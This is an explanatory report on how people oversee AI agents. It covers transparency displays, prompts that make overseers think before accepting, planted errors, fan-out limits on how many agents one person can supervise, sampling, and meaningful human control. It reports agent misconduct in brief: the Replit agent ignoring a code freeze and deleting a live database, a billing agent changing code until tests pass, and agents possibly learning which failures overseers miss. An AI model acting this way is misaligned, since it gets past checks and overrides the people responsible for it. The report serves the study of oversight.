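The coders' behaviour was partly a result of good training. Developers teach agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that freely edits other agents' work can cause harm of its own. A safety lead gets around this by having the whole system as its assignment, but it needs broad access to do the job. That is fairly safe in a shared folder of unfinished code. On a live database, an agent with permission to change everything could repeat what Amazon's Kiro did with an engineer's elevated access. There, the lead could have the power to inspect everything and halt the work,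 while a named person approves any repair. (How many such teams one person can follow is a separate question.)

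## Displays, prompts and training that support overseers

Researchers have tried to help overseers notice more errors by changing what they see, what they must do before approving something, and how they practise. Researchers have tested most of these measures on people who get advice from a machine one decision at a time, and only a few on people who oversee an AI agent.

### Displays of goals, reasons and forecasts

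In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an automated agent should show its operator. Its three levels resemble Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's goals and intentions, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 the results it expects. Researchers call a display "transparent" to the degree that it includes this information. In the billing session, level 1 might read "make the refund tests pass", level 2 "the old rounding rule fails a test", and level 3 "some refunds will change by a cent". Level 3 would have helped the developer most, but an agent can display a forecast only if it has made one.

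*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one of the more careful tests, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw only how heavily the program weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, they also saw its calculations and forecasts for each vehicle. The fuller display showed the program's errors. For example, if the program had left out the effect of rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph.

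With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often (by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations), decided faster and reported less workload. But they did not reject wrong advice more often, even though the screen showed the evidence against it. They became better at telling good advice from bad but also more inclined to agree, and these two effects cancelled out when the advice was wrong.

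Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found the same pattern when they pooled six experiments with similar tasks. Fuller displays led to more correct acceptances, faster decisions and higher trust, but no more correct rejections. The total number of good decisions would rise, because most of the advice is right and people refuse less of it, but the number of errors that get through would not fall.

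Results from other tasks are less consistent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on safety-critical work. The overall trend favours transparency, and only two experiments found that it raised workload. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others found no effect. Twelve of the 17 used people with no expertise in the task. A meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, found that transparency improved speed, error rates and situation awareness, but may lead people to over-rely on the system when it is wrong.

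The most relevant results for agents come from three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear operators. When displays showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment, operators responded faster and noticed more process deviations. In the third experiment, an agent-like system started up the whole plant by itself, and separate displays listed its current step, alerts and past actions. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that these displays brought no clear benefit, and that operators detected fewer process deviations and verified less of the system's information. The operators may have followed the agent's reports about the plant instead of monitoring the plant directly. Most displays for AI agents are like those in the third experiment.

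### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation gives the reasons for a particular output, and a confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely that output is to be right. Gaube and colleagues suggest that both may be prerequisites for effective oversight. But an explanation also gives people a reason to agree with the output, and a wrong output can come with a persuasive explanation. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who use generative AI have taken fluent writing and the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy.

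The experiment with uncrewed vehicles also tested confidence scores, which should show people what to check. About half the students saw whether the program was "highly" confident, which they learned meant 90%, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%. Overall, they did no better than students who didn't see the scores. When the program was less confident, they took longer and rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice. The scores changed how readily they agreed with the program but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

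Pilots benefited more from seeing a system's confidence in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which the system advised them about ice on the aircraft. Those who saw its confidence, updated case by case, were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But when the system reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always doing the opposite of what it advised, and some reported doing so. A confidence score of 60% gives no such shortcut, so the overseer still has to check the advice and needs a way to do it.

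Overseers may benefit more from a general description of how a system works than from a confidence score for each case. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that performance improved substantially when the instructions described simple features of the automation's algorithm, but a valid confidence measure on each trial didn't help. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a page for developers describing the agent's tendency to change code until the tests pass, including code that the tests cover poorly.

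### A redesigned log for a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays on an actual AI agent, Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser for its user and shows a plan, a description of each action, screenshots and summaries. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

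Participants found the log long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. A display built from the agent's own account will also repeat the agent's mistakes. After one participant had added two side dishes to the pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

In the second study, another 12 people used three summary designs to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They found the most errors with a summary of what the task required and how the agent had met those requirements, and they also liked this design best. They found the fewest with a flowchart of the process, which was the least popular. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been "reasonable". An overview of the steps made this problem worse because a sensible plan can contain a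 badly executed step.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a single display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the aquarium task, for example, one such assumption might be that a two-year-old needs a ticket. The third study, again with 12 people, compared it with the original display:

| Measure | Effect of the new display (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | −0.65 |
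| Accuracy of the final judgment | +0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | +0.85 |

The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is still a bad sign. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how careful and successful reviewers think they were) from effective oversight (finding and fixing the error). The new display seems to have raised perceived oversight much more than effective oversight.

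Better displays also won't help much if overseers can't act on what they see. *AgentGUI* (2026) notes that tools for inspecting an agent's work often provide no way to redirect it, while tools for steering often work with only one agent program. The National Academies had already recommended that researchers study directability alongside transparency. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers. In that comparison, the choice of strategy had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them. If that holds generally, designers may gain more by preventing bad actions than by describing them well.

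### Prompts to think before accepting

Most people who see a recommendation before they think for themselves end up close to it. "Cognitive forcing" changes the order or timing so that they have to do some thinking of their own. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people who made nutrition decisions with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

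These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the answer and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so the overseers who most need them may benefit least. In a 2024 study of people solving logic puzzles, Siddharth Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were useful. How much a person tended to over-rely on the AI was a key predictor of how they used each kind. A company might therefore have to measure how much each overseer over-relies on AI, then fit the prompts to that person.

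The nearest equivalent with AI agents is to involve users in planning before the agent starts. This also makes people think early, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which it didn't lead to appropriate trust, possibly because a plan is easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. But rounding would not have appeared in the billing agent's plan, because the problem only arose at action 400.

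Deciding first is also harder when the output is 170 edits instead of one answer, because the developer can't write a rival version of the code without losing the benefit of the agent. An easier variant would be to write down a few things that must not have changed before opening the agent's summary. For example, "A customer gets back exactly what they paid" takes ten seconds to write and suggests a test that would have exposed the refund error. Most reviewers in the silent-error experiment fell short at thinking of a risk specific to the task. This variant would address that problem, but nobody seems to have tested it.

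### Warnings and apologies

Some systems try to detect misplaced trust from what people do. In a 2020 experiment, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada had 116 people use a simulated drone to look for potholes. Participants could rely on the drone's automatic inspection, which became less reliable in some weather, or inspect the road themselves. When someone kept relying on the automatic inspection in that weather, the program showed a simple cue. These cues led people to adjust their reliance, which a continuous display of the system's state hadn't reliably done.

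The method works only if the program has a measure of the automation's current reliability to compare with the person's behaviour. Okamura and Yamada set the reliability themselves. Nobody knows how reliable an agent is on a new kind of task, and a warning system based on guesses will produce false alarms. The system could still use cruder signs, such as a developer approving a change to payment code in two seconds.

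After a system fails, the usual worry is that people will trust it too little. In 2023 Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared four responses a robot might give after repeated mistakes (apologising, denying the mistake, explaining it or promising to do better). None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial worked worst.

The limited effect of apologies is good for oversight, because an apology doesn't make an agent more reliable. An overseer who trusts an agent again because it apologized is worse calibrated than before. A useful account of a failure would let the overseer check what has changed. The Replit agent's admission that it had acted without permission gave its user no reason to expect better next time, but removing its access to the production database would have.

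### Planted errors and practice

People who have never seen a system fail tend to check it less. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. They let some of them see the program fail during training, and this group later checked more of its diagnoses than the others did. Hospitals, airlines and AI companies already warn people that a system may fail, which is easier than exposing them to failures.

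An organisation can also plant errors in real work and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. This gives reviewers feedback that they never get from silent errors, and Dissanayake and colleagues saw reviewers catch more errors after similar feedback. Reviewers also encounter errors more often, and the baggage-screening experiments suggest that this will make them look more carefully. For example, if one agent change in 1,000 contains a serious error and a company plants 20 more in every 1,000, reviewers will encounter an error about once in 50 changes.

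Planted errors give only a rough measure of an individual reviewer. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 70%. Twenty planted errors are enough to show that a team is missing most errors, but not enough to rank its members. Planted errors also have to be harmless if someone approves them. Anthropic ensured this in its experiment with professional testers by changing only the text of a request. A company that planted a false line in real billing code would need a reliable way to remove it before release. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the kind of error a company tends to plant.

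Practising without the agent addresses the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

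If developers are similar, they won't forget how to write a loop, but they may lose the ability to keep a program's structure in mind and sense where it might break, which are the skills an overseer needs. A developer who works without an agent one day in ten gives up to a tenth of the agent's benefit, and no experiment has yet shown whether that is enough practice to keep those skills.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

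Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond the difficulty of any one review. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reasons roughly as follows:

1. Overseeing an agent takes sustained attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task.
2. People keep these abilities by using them, and an agent gives them fewer occasions to do so.
3. Current agents produce more material than users can review and repeatedly ask for approval, so users resort to shortcuts.
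4. Companies may treat the resulting approvals as signs of success and train later models on them.
5. Those models then learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans, and oversight gets weaker still.

The evidence for the second step has grown. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI system and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Both are weaker evidence of a lasting loss.

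These findings show what can happen when people stop doing a task themselves. The slogan is a stronger claim, that overseeing itself does the damage. Casner's results suggest otherwise, because pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising kept more of their skill. An overseer who investigates an agent's work and sometimes rejects it might learn from it. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of passive approval, which many current products encourage.

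The fourth and fifth steps are a hypothesis about training. They could happen even if no developer wants tired users, as long as the company rewards approval after it has stopped meaning that someone examined the work. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want companies to compare approvals with an independent measure of oversight quality before training on those approvals. Planted errors could provide that measure.

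Their remedies fall into six groups, and the evidence behind them varies a good deal:

| Group | Proposed measures | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record your own view first; choose when to see the AI's answer; answer a question before approving | Forcing designs reduced over-reliance on simulated advice; planning with agents didn't produce appropriate trust |
| Choice of decisions | Set limits within which the agent needs no approval; review related changes together; run automatic checks first | Anthropic's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did; reviewing in batches lacks a comparable test |
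| Monitoring | Track review times and refusals; plant errors; compare the agent's summaries with its logs | Feedback helped in short coding tasks; the effect of tracking overseers is unknown |
| Training | Practise unaided; learn what errors to expect | Exposure to failures increased checking in a simulated plant |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | Breaks restored vigilance in Mackworth's clock experiment |
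| Roles | Appoint experts; separate overseers from those who benefit from approval; drop output targets | Mostly argument and experience from organisations |

Mitchell and colleagues describe two of their monitoring ideas as new. One is to track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since they reason that a reviewer who asks nothing has probably stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people are judged by it. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company records review times can leave the page open without reading it.

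They also answer the claim that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way, which is harder to judge. Agents may also change faster than people can adapt to them. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because adapting badly would do less harm if agents needed less supervision.

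### Whether the remedies use up the attention they should save

One objection to these measures is that nearly all of them give overseers more to read, answer or practise, when overseers were already short of attention. Some evidence supports this. Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose for each mission whether to open the fuller display. It was free and appeared at once, but people opened it on only 41% of missions on average. In the second of two experiments, 21 of 88 participants never opened it. People opened it more often when a mission looked difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Overseers who decide for themselves when to look more closely may therefore miss high-stakes cases that look easy.

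Extra information also takes attention that overseers need for the work itself. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. Some failed to step in because they were following the agent's conversation instead of the website, or because they missed details in a reduced view of the page. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people who are less able to control their attention may benefit less from a display with more information.

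On the other side, the fuller displays in the vehicle experiments made decisions faster and reduced workload, and the redesigned log helped people find an agent's errors sooner. A good display saves attention by replacing a search that the overseer would otherwise have to make. The objection is right about some measures and wrong about others, and the checking rule gives a way to tell them apart. A measure that raises the share of errors an overseer catches by Δd, and adds Δc to the cost of each check, is worth using when

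(1 − r) × Δd × L > Δc,

where r is again the agent's reliability and L the loss from an error that gets through.

In the earlier example, the agent is 99% reliable and each error loses $10,000. A prompt that raises the catch rate from 40% to 50% then saves $10 per check, which pays for six minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour. If the agent is 99.9% reliable, the same improvement pays for only 36 seconds. A display that doesn't change the catch rate is worth having only if it saves time. The fuller displays left the catch rate unchanged but did save time. However, if a display makes people more confident in wrong answers, they may skip a later check that would have caught the error, and the rule leaves out that loss.

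How often a measure applies matters just as much. A 30-second question before every action would take longer than the billing session. Asking it only before irreversible actions would take a few minutes but would miss the refund edit. A ten-minute check at the end, in which the developer lists what must not have changed and tests it, could catch that edit and would take far less time than reading all 170 actions.

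Other measures, such as breaks, audits and separate roles, add no work for the overseer during the review. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these keep working even when an overseer's judgment has weakened. They do take staff time, which small teams may not have. The developer in the billing session wanted the new payment provider running but also had to decide whether the agent's work was good enough. A colleague with no stake in the deadline would have found it easier to send the work back, but someone who runs an online shop alone has no colleague to ask.

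## How many agents one person can oversee

A developer waiting 20 minutes for an agent to finish will probably start a second one, and then a third. Researchers who study robots have long had a measure of this limit called "fan-out", which is the number of machines one person can control at once without their performance falling below an acceptable level.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003. As *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains, it depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance drops below a minimum standard. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it going again. Then

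N = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a developer's attention. The developer can attend to five other agents in those 20 minutes, and so can oversee six in total. This is the maximum because it leaves the developer no free time.

The formula assumes that the developer can turn to each agent at once and knows immediately what it was doing. Mary Cummings and colleagues added the time that machines lose because this isn't so. A machine may wait while the operator works out what is going on, while the operator is busy with another machine, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. With this waiting time (WT) included,

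N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If the developer needs three more minutes to recover the context each time, the result is 20/7 + 1, or about 3.9 agents, roughly two fewer than without the extra time.

### Experiments with robots and drones

In 2008 Cummings and Paul Mitchell applied the longer formula to a simulation in which one operator controlled several drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what the drones were doing. The prediction fell by 36% even for highly automated drones, which needed the operator only for exceptions and should have caused less waiting.

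Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had tested the limit more directly a year earlier by asking 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, both performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. Olsen and Wood found a similar ceiling in a simulated search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, although Olsen and Wood thought the number depended heavily on the task.

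Other tasks give very different numbers. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) put fan-out at 1.66 for a robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 for one that could. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of a person's time that one machine takes up, so these robots took up about 60% and 43% of their operator's time. Even when the robots could plan, one operator didn't have enough time for three of them.

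Queues also form well before an operator is overwhelmed. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested three ways for a remote operator to help automated vehicles stopped at road works. Average waits grew as requests increased. They were shortest when the operator planned a path for the vehicle and longest when the operator guided its trajectory, so waiting time depends on how people intervene as well as how often.

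The time each interaction takes may also vary. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder when more robots in a swarm were active, particularly in longer sessions. Fan-out measured in the first ten minutes could therefore overstate how many agents a person can oversee for a whole afternoon.

### Why the formula fits AI agents badly

The simple formula works best when requests arrive at regular intervals, but agents' requests don't. If the times in the six-agent example vary randomly around the same averages, as the gaps between phone calls do, requests bunch together and then stop. Each request then waits almost six minutes on average before the developer gets to it, yet the developer has nothing to do for about a fifth of the time.

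The variation may be even greater in practice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives figures from Anthropic for how long Claude Code works before it stops. By January 2026 the median was about 45 seconds, but one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If each stop needs four minutes of a person's attention, the median stretch gives a fan-out of 1.2 and a 45-minute stretch gives a fan-out of 12.

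Fan-out also treats all machines as interchangeable. One coding agent may be changing the colour of a button while another is changing how customers pay, and a developer who answers their questions in order of arrival could leave the payment question until last. The agents' reports don't help much with setting priorities. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), an Anthropic engineer complains that agents report a juice box that needs opening with as much concern as a cut finger, meaning that they make minor problems sound as urgent as serious ones.

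Silent errors are the biggest problem. Neglect time should end when the work stops being good enough, but for a coding agent, only the time until its next request is easy to measure. In the billing session, the agent stopped for approval about every nine minutes, but never about the refund edit. If neglect time is measured by requests, an agent that never asks for anything has unlimited fan-out, however many mistakes it makes.

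Overseers can also raise their fan-out by checking each agent less carefully. If the developer spends one minute on each agent instead of four, the formula gives 21 agents instead of 6. A company that set a target for agents per person would reward this, unless it also measured how many errors got through.

One legitimate way to raise fan-out is to give many machines the same instruction at once, so the person spends less time on each. Developers do something like this when they write a file of rules that all their agents read, but a mistake in that file affects every agent.

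### Developers running several coding agents

The best direct evidence on coding agents comes from *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). They first interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several agents. Eight of them usually ran three at a time, and most ran between two and four. The most anyone had run on their own machine was eight, though one developer had handed small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

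All 14 developers said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. One described focusing on one window and then being unable to remember or find what they had told the agent in another. Cummings's formula accounts for the time needed to reorient after such a switch. Developers also missed questions and errors, and some agents waited for an answer until someone happened to look. Agents could also interfere with each other's work, which the fan-out formula ignores. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

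Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that identifies which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, summarizes each agent's work, and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished, got stuck or asked a question. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six tasks in another project without it. The researchers varied the order and which project was paired with the tool.

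| Measure (average) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent successfully (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

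The tool raised the rate of work by 63% and let people run about one more agent. The measures in the last two rows didn't change significantly, although 16 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Four people said the agents' output was easier to verify with the tool, three said it was easier without it, and nine saw no difference.

The dashboard seems to have reduced waiting time without making anyone better at judging the work, and some participants thought it made them worse. Switching between windows had forced them to work out what each agent was doing. With the dashboard they no longer had to do this, so they lost the knowledge they had gained from it. One participant reported "not thinking as hard", and another felt less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

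The experiment is weak evidence about whether people can oversee three agents well, because it didn't require them to review any code. The researchers checked only that each completed task corresponded to a real change in the program. Reviewing the code would have made each agent take up much more of a person's time. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while people who are concentrating read 20 to 40. Even with the slowest agent and the fastest reader, one minute of writing takes three and a half minutes to read, which gives a fan-out of about 1.3. Agents also spend time on searches and tests, so the true figure would be somewhat higher, but a developer who wants to read everything can't supervise many agents.

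### Managing agents at Anthropic

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied a workplace where running several agents is normal. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. They drew on personnel records, data from the agents, calendars and messages. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*.

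Employees increasingly use agents to manage other agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools to see what agents are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. Some employees have an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and some have one agent review another's output. These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of their day employees spend on supervision.

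Agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. That would be a serious failure for a drone, which burns fuel while it waits. A paused coding agent costs little and can't do any damage, so agents that don't pause are a greater concern for oversight. Hochstein notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

At 250 words a minute, an Anthropic employee in marketing would need 12 hours to read what their agents write in a week. An employee in finance would need 43 hours, and one in engineering or research would need 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent a full working day reading would get through about 2% of the text. These figures may be quite different at other companies, because Anthropic sells the agents and its staff are unusually skilled at using them and strongly encouraged to do so.

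### Checking a random sample

That 2% can be chosen at random. SAS's *The need for AI safeguards with human in the loop systems* (2025) describes a "random" stop, at which an AI system pauses randomly selected runs so that a person can check their quality. The purpose is to find out how well the system is working, not to approve each run.

The number of checks this takes follows from a short calculation. If a share p of actions contain a fault and the reviewer recognises a share d of the faults they see, each random check finds a fault with probability p × d. The chance that n checks find nothing is (1 − pd)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the reviewer therefore needs

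n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd).

| Actions with a fault | Checks needed if the reviewer recognises every fault | Checks needed if the reviewer recognises 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 74 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 748 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7,488 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 749,000 |

The 40% is close to the share of silent errors that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a fault rate of 1 in 100 would require about 2,200 checks.

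The formula doesn't include the total number of actions, so a company needs 748 checks whether its agents take 100,000 actions a week or a million. At 30 seconds each, the checks take a little over six hours. Sampling therefore remains practical as the number of actions grows, unlike approving every action. If all 748 checks find no fault, that is good evidence that fewer than 1 action in 100 is faulty.

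This holds only if the checks are independent. Faults probably cluster, because an agent that misunderstands a task will get many steps wrong in the same session, so checking 748 actions from three sessions provides much less information than checking 748 actions from 748 sessions. An action can also be hard to judge by itself. The edit to the rounding rule looks harmless to someone who hasn't seen the failed test that led to it, and d could then be far below 40%. Checking whole tasks would give reviewers more context, but each check would take much longer.

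### Rare disasters and weighting by risk

Sampling measures faults much better than it prevents them. If agents take 100,000 actions a week and 1% are faulty, there are 1,000 faults. In the 748 checks, the reviewer sees seven or eight of them and recognises about three, so about 997 get through. Those three are still useful if they show a pattern. If two of them concern refunds, the company can add a test that every agent has to pass, which may prevent hundreds of similar errors the following week.

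A one-off disaster gives reviewers no earlier pattern to learn from. Suppose one of the 100,000 actions deletes a live database. The chance that a random sample of 748 includes it is about 0.75%, and the chance that the sample includes it and the reviewer recognises it is 0.3%. Even then, a review on Friday can't prevent a deletion that happened on Monday. Months of clean samples would give no assurance either, because a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 actions perfectly to have a good chance of finding one like it.

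A reviewer can do much better by checking the irreversible actions first. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample, 100,000 actions would include 800 irreversible ones. Checking all 800 before they run, at 30 seconds each, takes less than seven hours, only slightly longer than checking the random sample. If the deletion is among them, the chance of stopping it rises from 0.3% to 40%, which is still too low for a company that can't risk losing the database.

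The random sample is still necessary because the person or program that decides which actions count as risky will miss some. Random checks of the remaining 99,200 actions can reveal kinds of danger that nobody had listed. The two sets of results have to stay separate, because combining them can overstate the overall fault rate. Suppose 5% of the irreversible actions and 1% of the others contain faults. A reviewer who checked all 800 of the first kind and 748 of the second, and recognised every fault, would find about 47 faults in 1,548 checks. That is a fault rate of 3%, but the rate across all 100,000 actions is about 1%.

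Reviewing only irreversible actions would also have missed the refund edit. A second criterion, such as any change to code that handles money, would have included it. If 12 of the agent's 170 edits met this criterion, the developer could have spent two minutes on each and finished in under half an hour. Since the refund edit would have been among the 12, the chance of catching the error would have been the developer's 40% chance of recognising it, compared with about 3% from reading 12 edits at random.

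## Control without following every decision

Sampling and risk-based review leave most of an agent's actions unseen, so controlling the agent must mean something other than checking each action. Philosophers and lawyers faced this problem earlier when debating weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one that was also intended for civilian systems.

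### Tracking and tracing

Their definition has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if things were different. In one example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a military system has to detect whether children are present at a target and change its behaviour accordingly. A single correct decision doesn't establish that it does this. They also describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies well, but did so by looking for snow in the background. The billing agent made a similar substitution. It responded to whether the tests passed,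 which usually coincided with correct refunds but did not at action 400.

The tracing condition comes from theories of moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Similarly, a developer who is asleep when an agent deletes a database may be responsible because they gave it the password.

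Neither condition requires anyone to watch each step. The system can track the reasons of designers, programmers or lawmakers as well as the operator's. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this view with classic control engineering, which concentrates on the causal link between controller and machine. Being present isn't enough for meaningful control, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information to influence anything important. The ten approvals in the billing session therefore added little control in this sense, and less than a refund test written beforehand by the developer would have added.

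### Whether the definition is too weak

A system can meet both conditions and still do harm, because the people whose reasons it tracks may have bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this by calling meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

More practically, the definition doesn't guarantee that the operator can stop the system. A self-driving car that refuses to run a red light for its passenger is tracking the lawmakers' reasons, and few people would object. But an agent that ignored its user because of what it took to be someone else's reasons would be much harder to defend, because the user couldn't easily check that it had those reasons right. A working stop control should probably be a separate requirement.

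In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) points out that the relevant reasons sometimes don't favour a single action. Suppose a shop has equally good reasons to round refunds up, which pleases customers, and to round them to the nearest cent, which keeps the accounts simple. An agent that picks either rule has responded to the reasons, but no person has made the choice. Kozlovski also notes that the framework leaves open what "understanding" a system means. It could mean knowing how the system typically behaves, or knowing its inner logic, which few users of an AI agent could claim to know.

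The conditions are demanding when someone tests them, for instance by changing the refund policy and checking whether the agent's code changes with it. Kozlovski rejects the reading that an organisation can satisfy them just by naming a responsible person, which would make them weak. In his account of the Tempe crash, arbitrarily making the safety driver responsible would not achieve tracing, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act.

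### Limits set in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the tracking condition to agents. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines some meeting requests. Each refusal is easy to justify, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would object to the pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

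They conclude that the leader has to state such commitments before the agent starts, in what they call a "normative agenda". It sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. A person therefore still steps in during the work when the agenda requires it. The leader then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

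An agenda works only if something makes the agent follow it. Replit's coding agent, for example, ignored a company founder's code freeze. A limit outside the agent is stronger than an instruction to it. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders, and users can run its commands in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other files and the network. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a small test of written rules and external limits, an external gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps.

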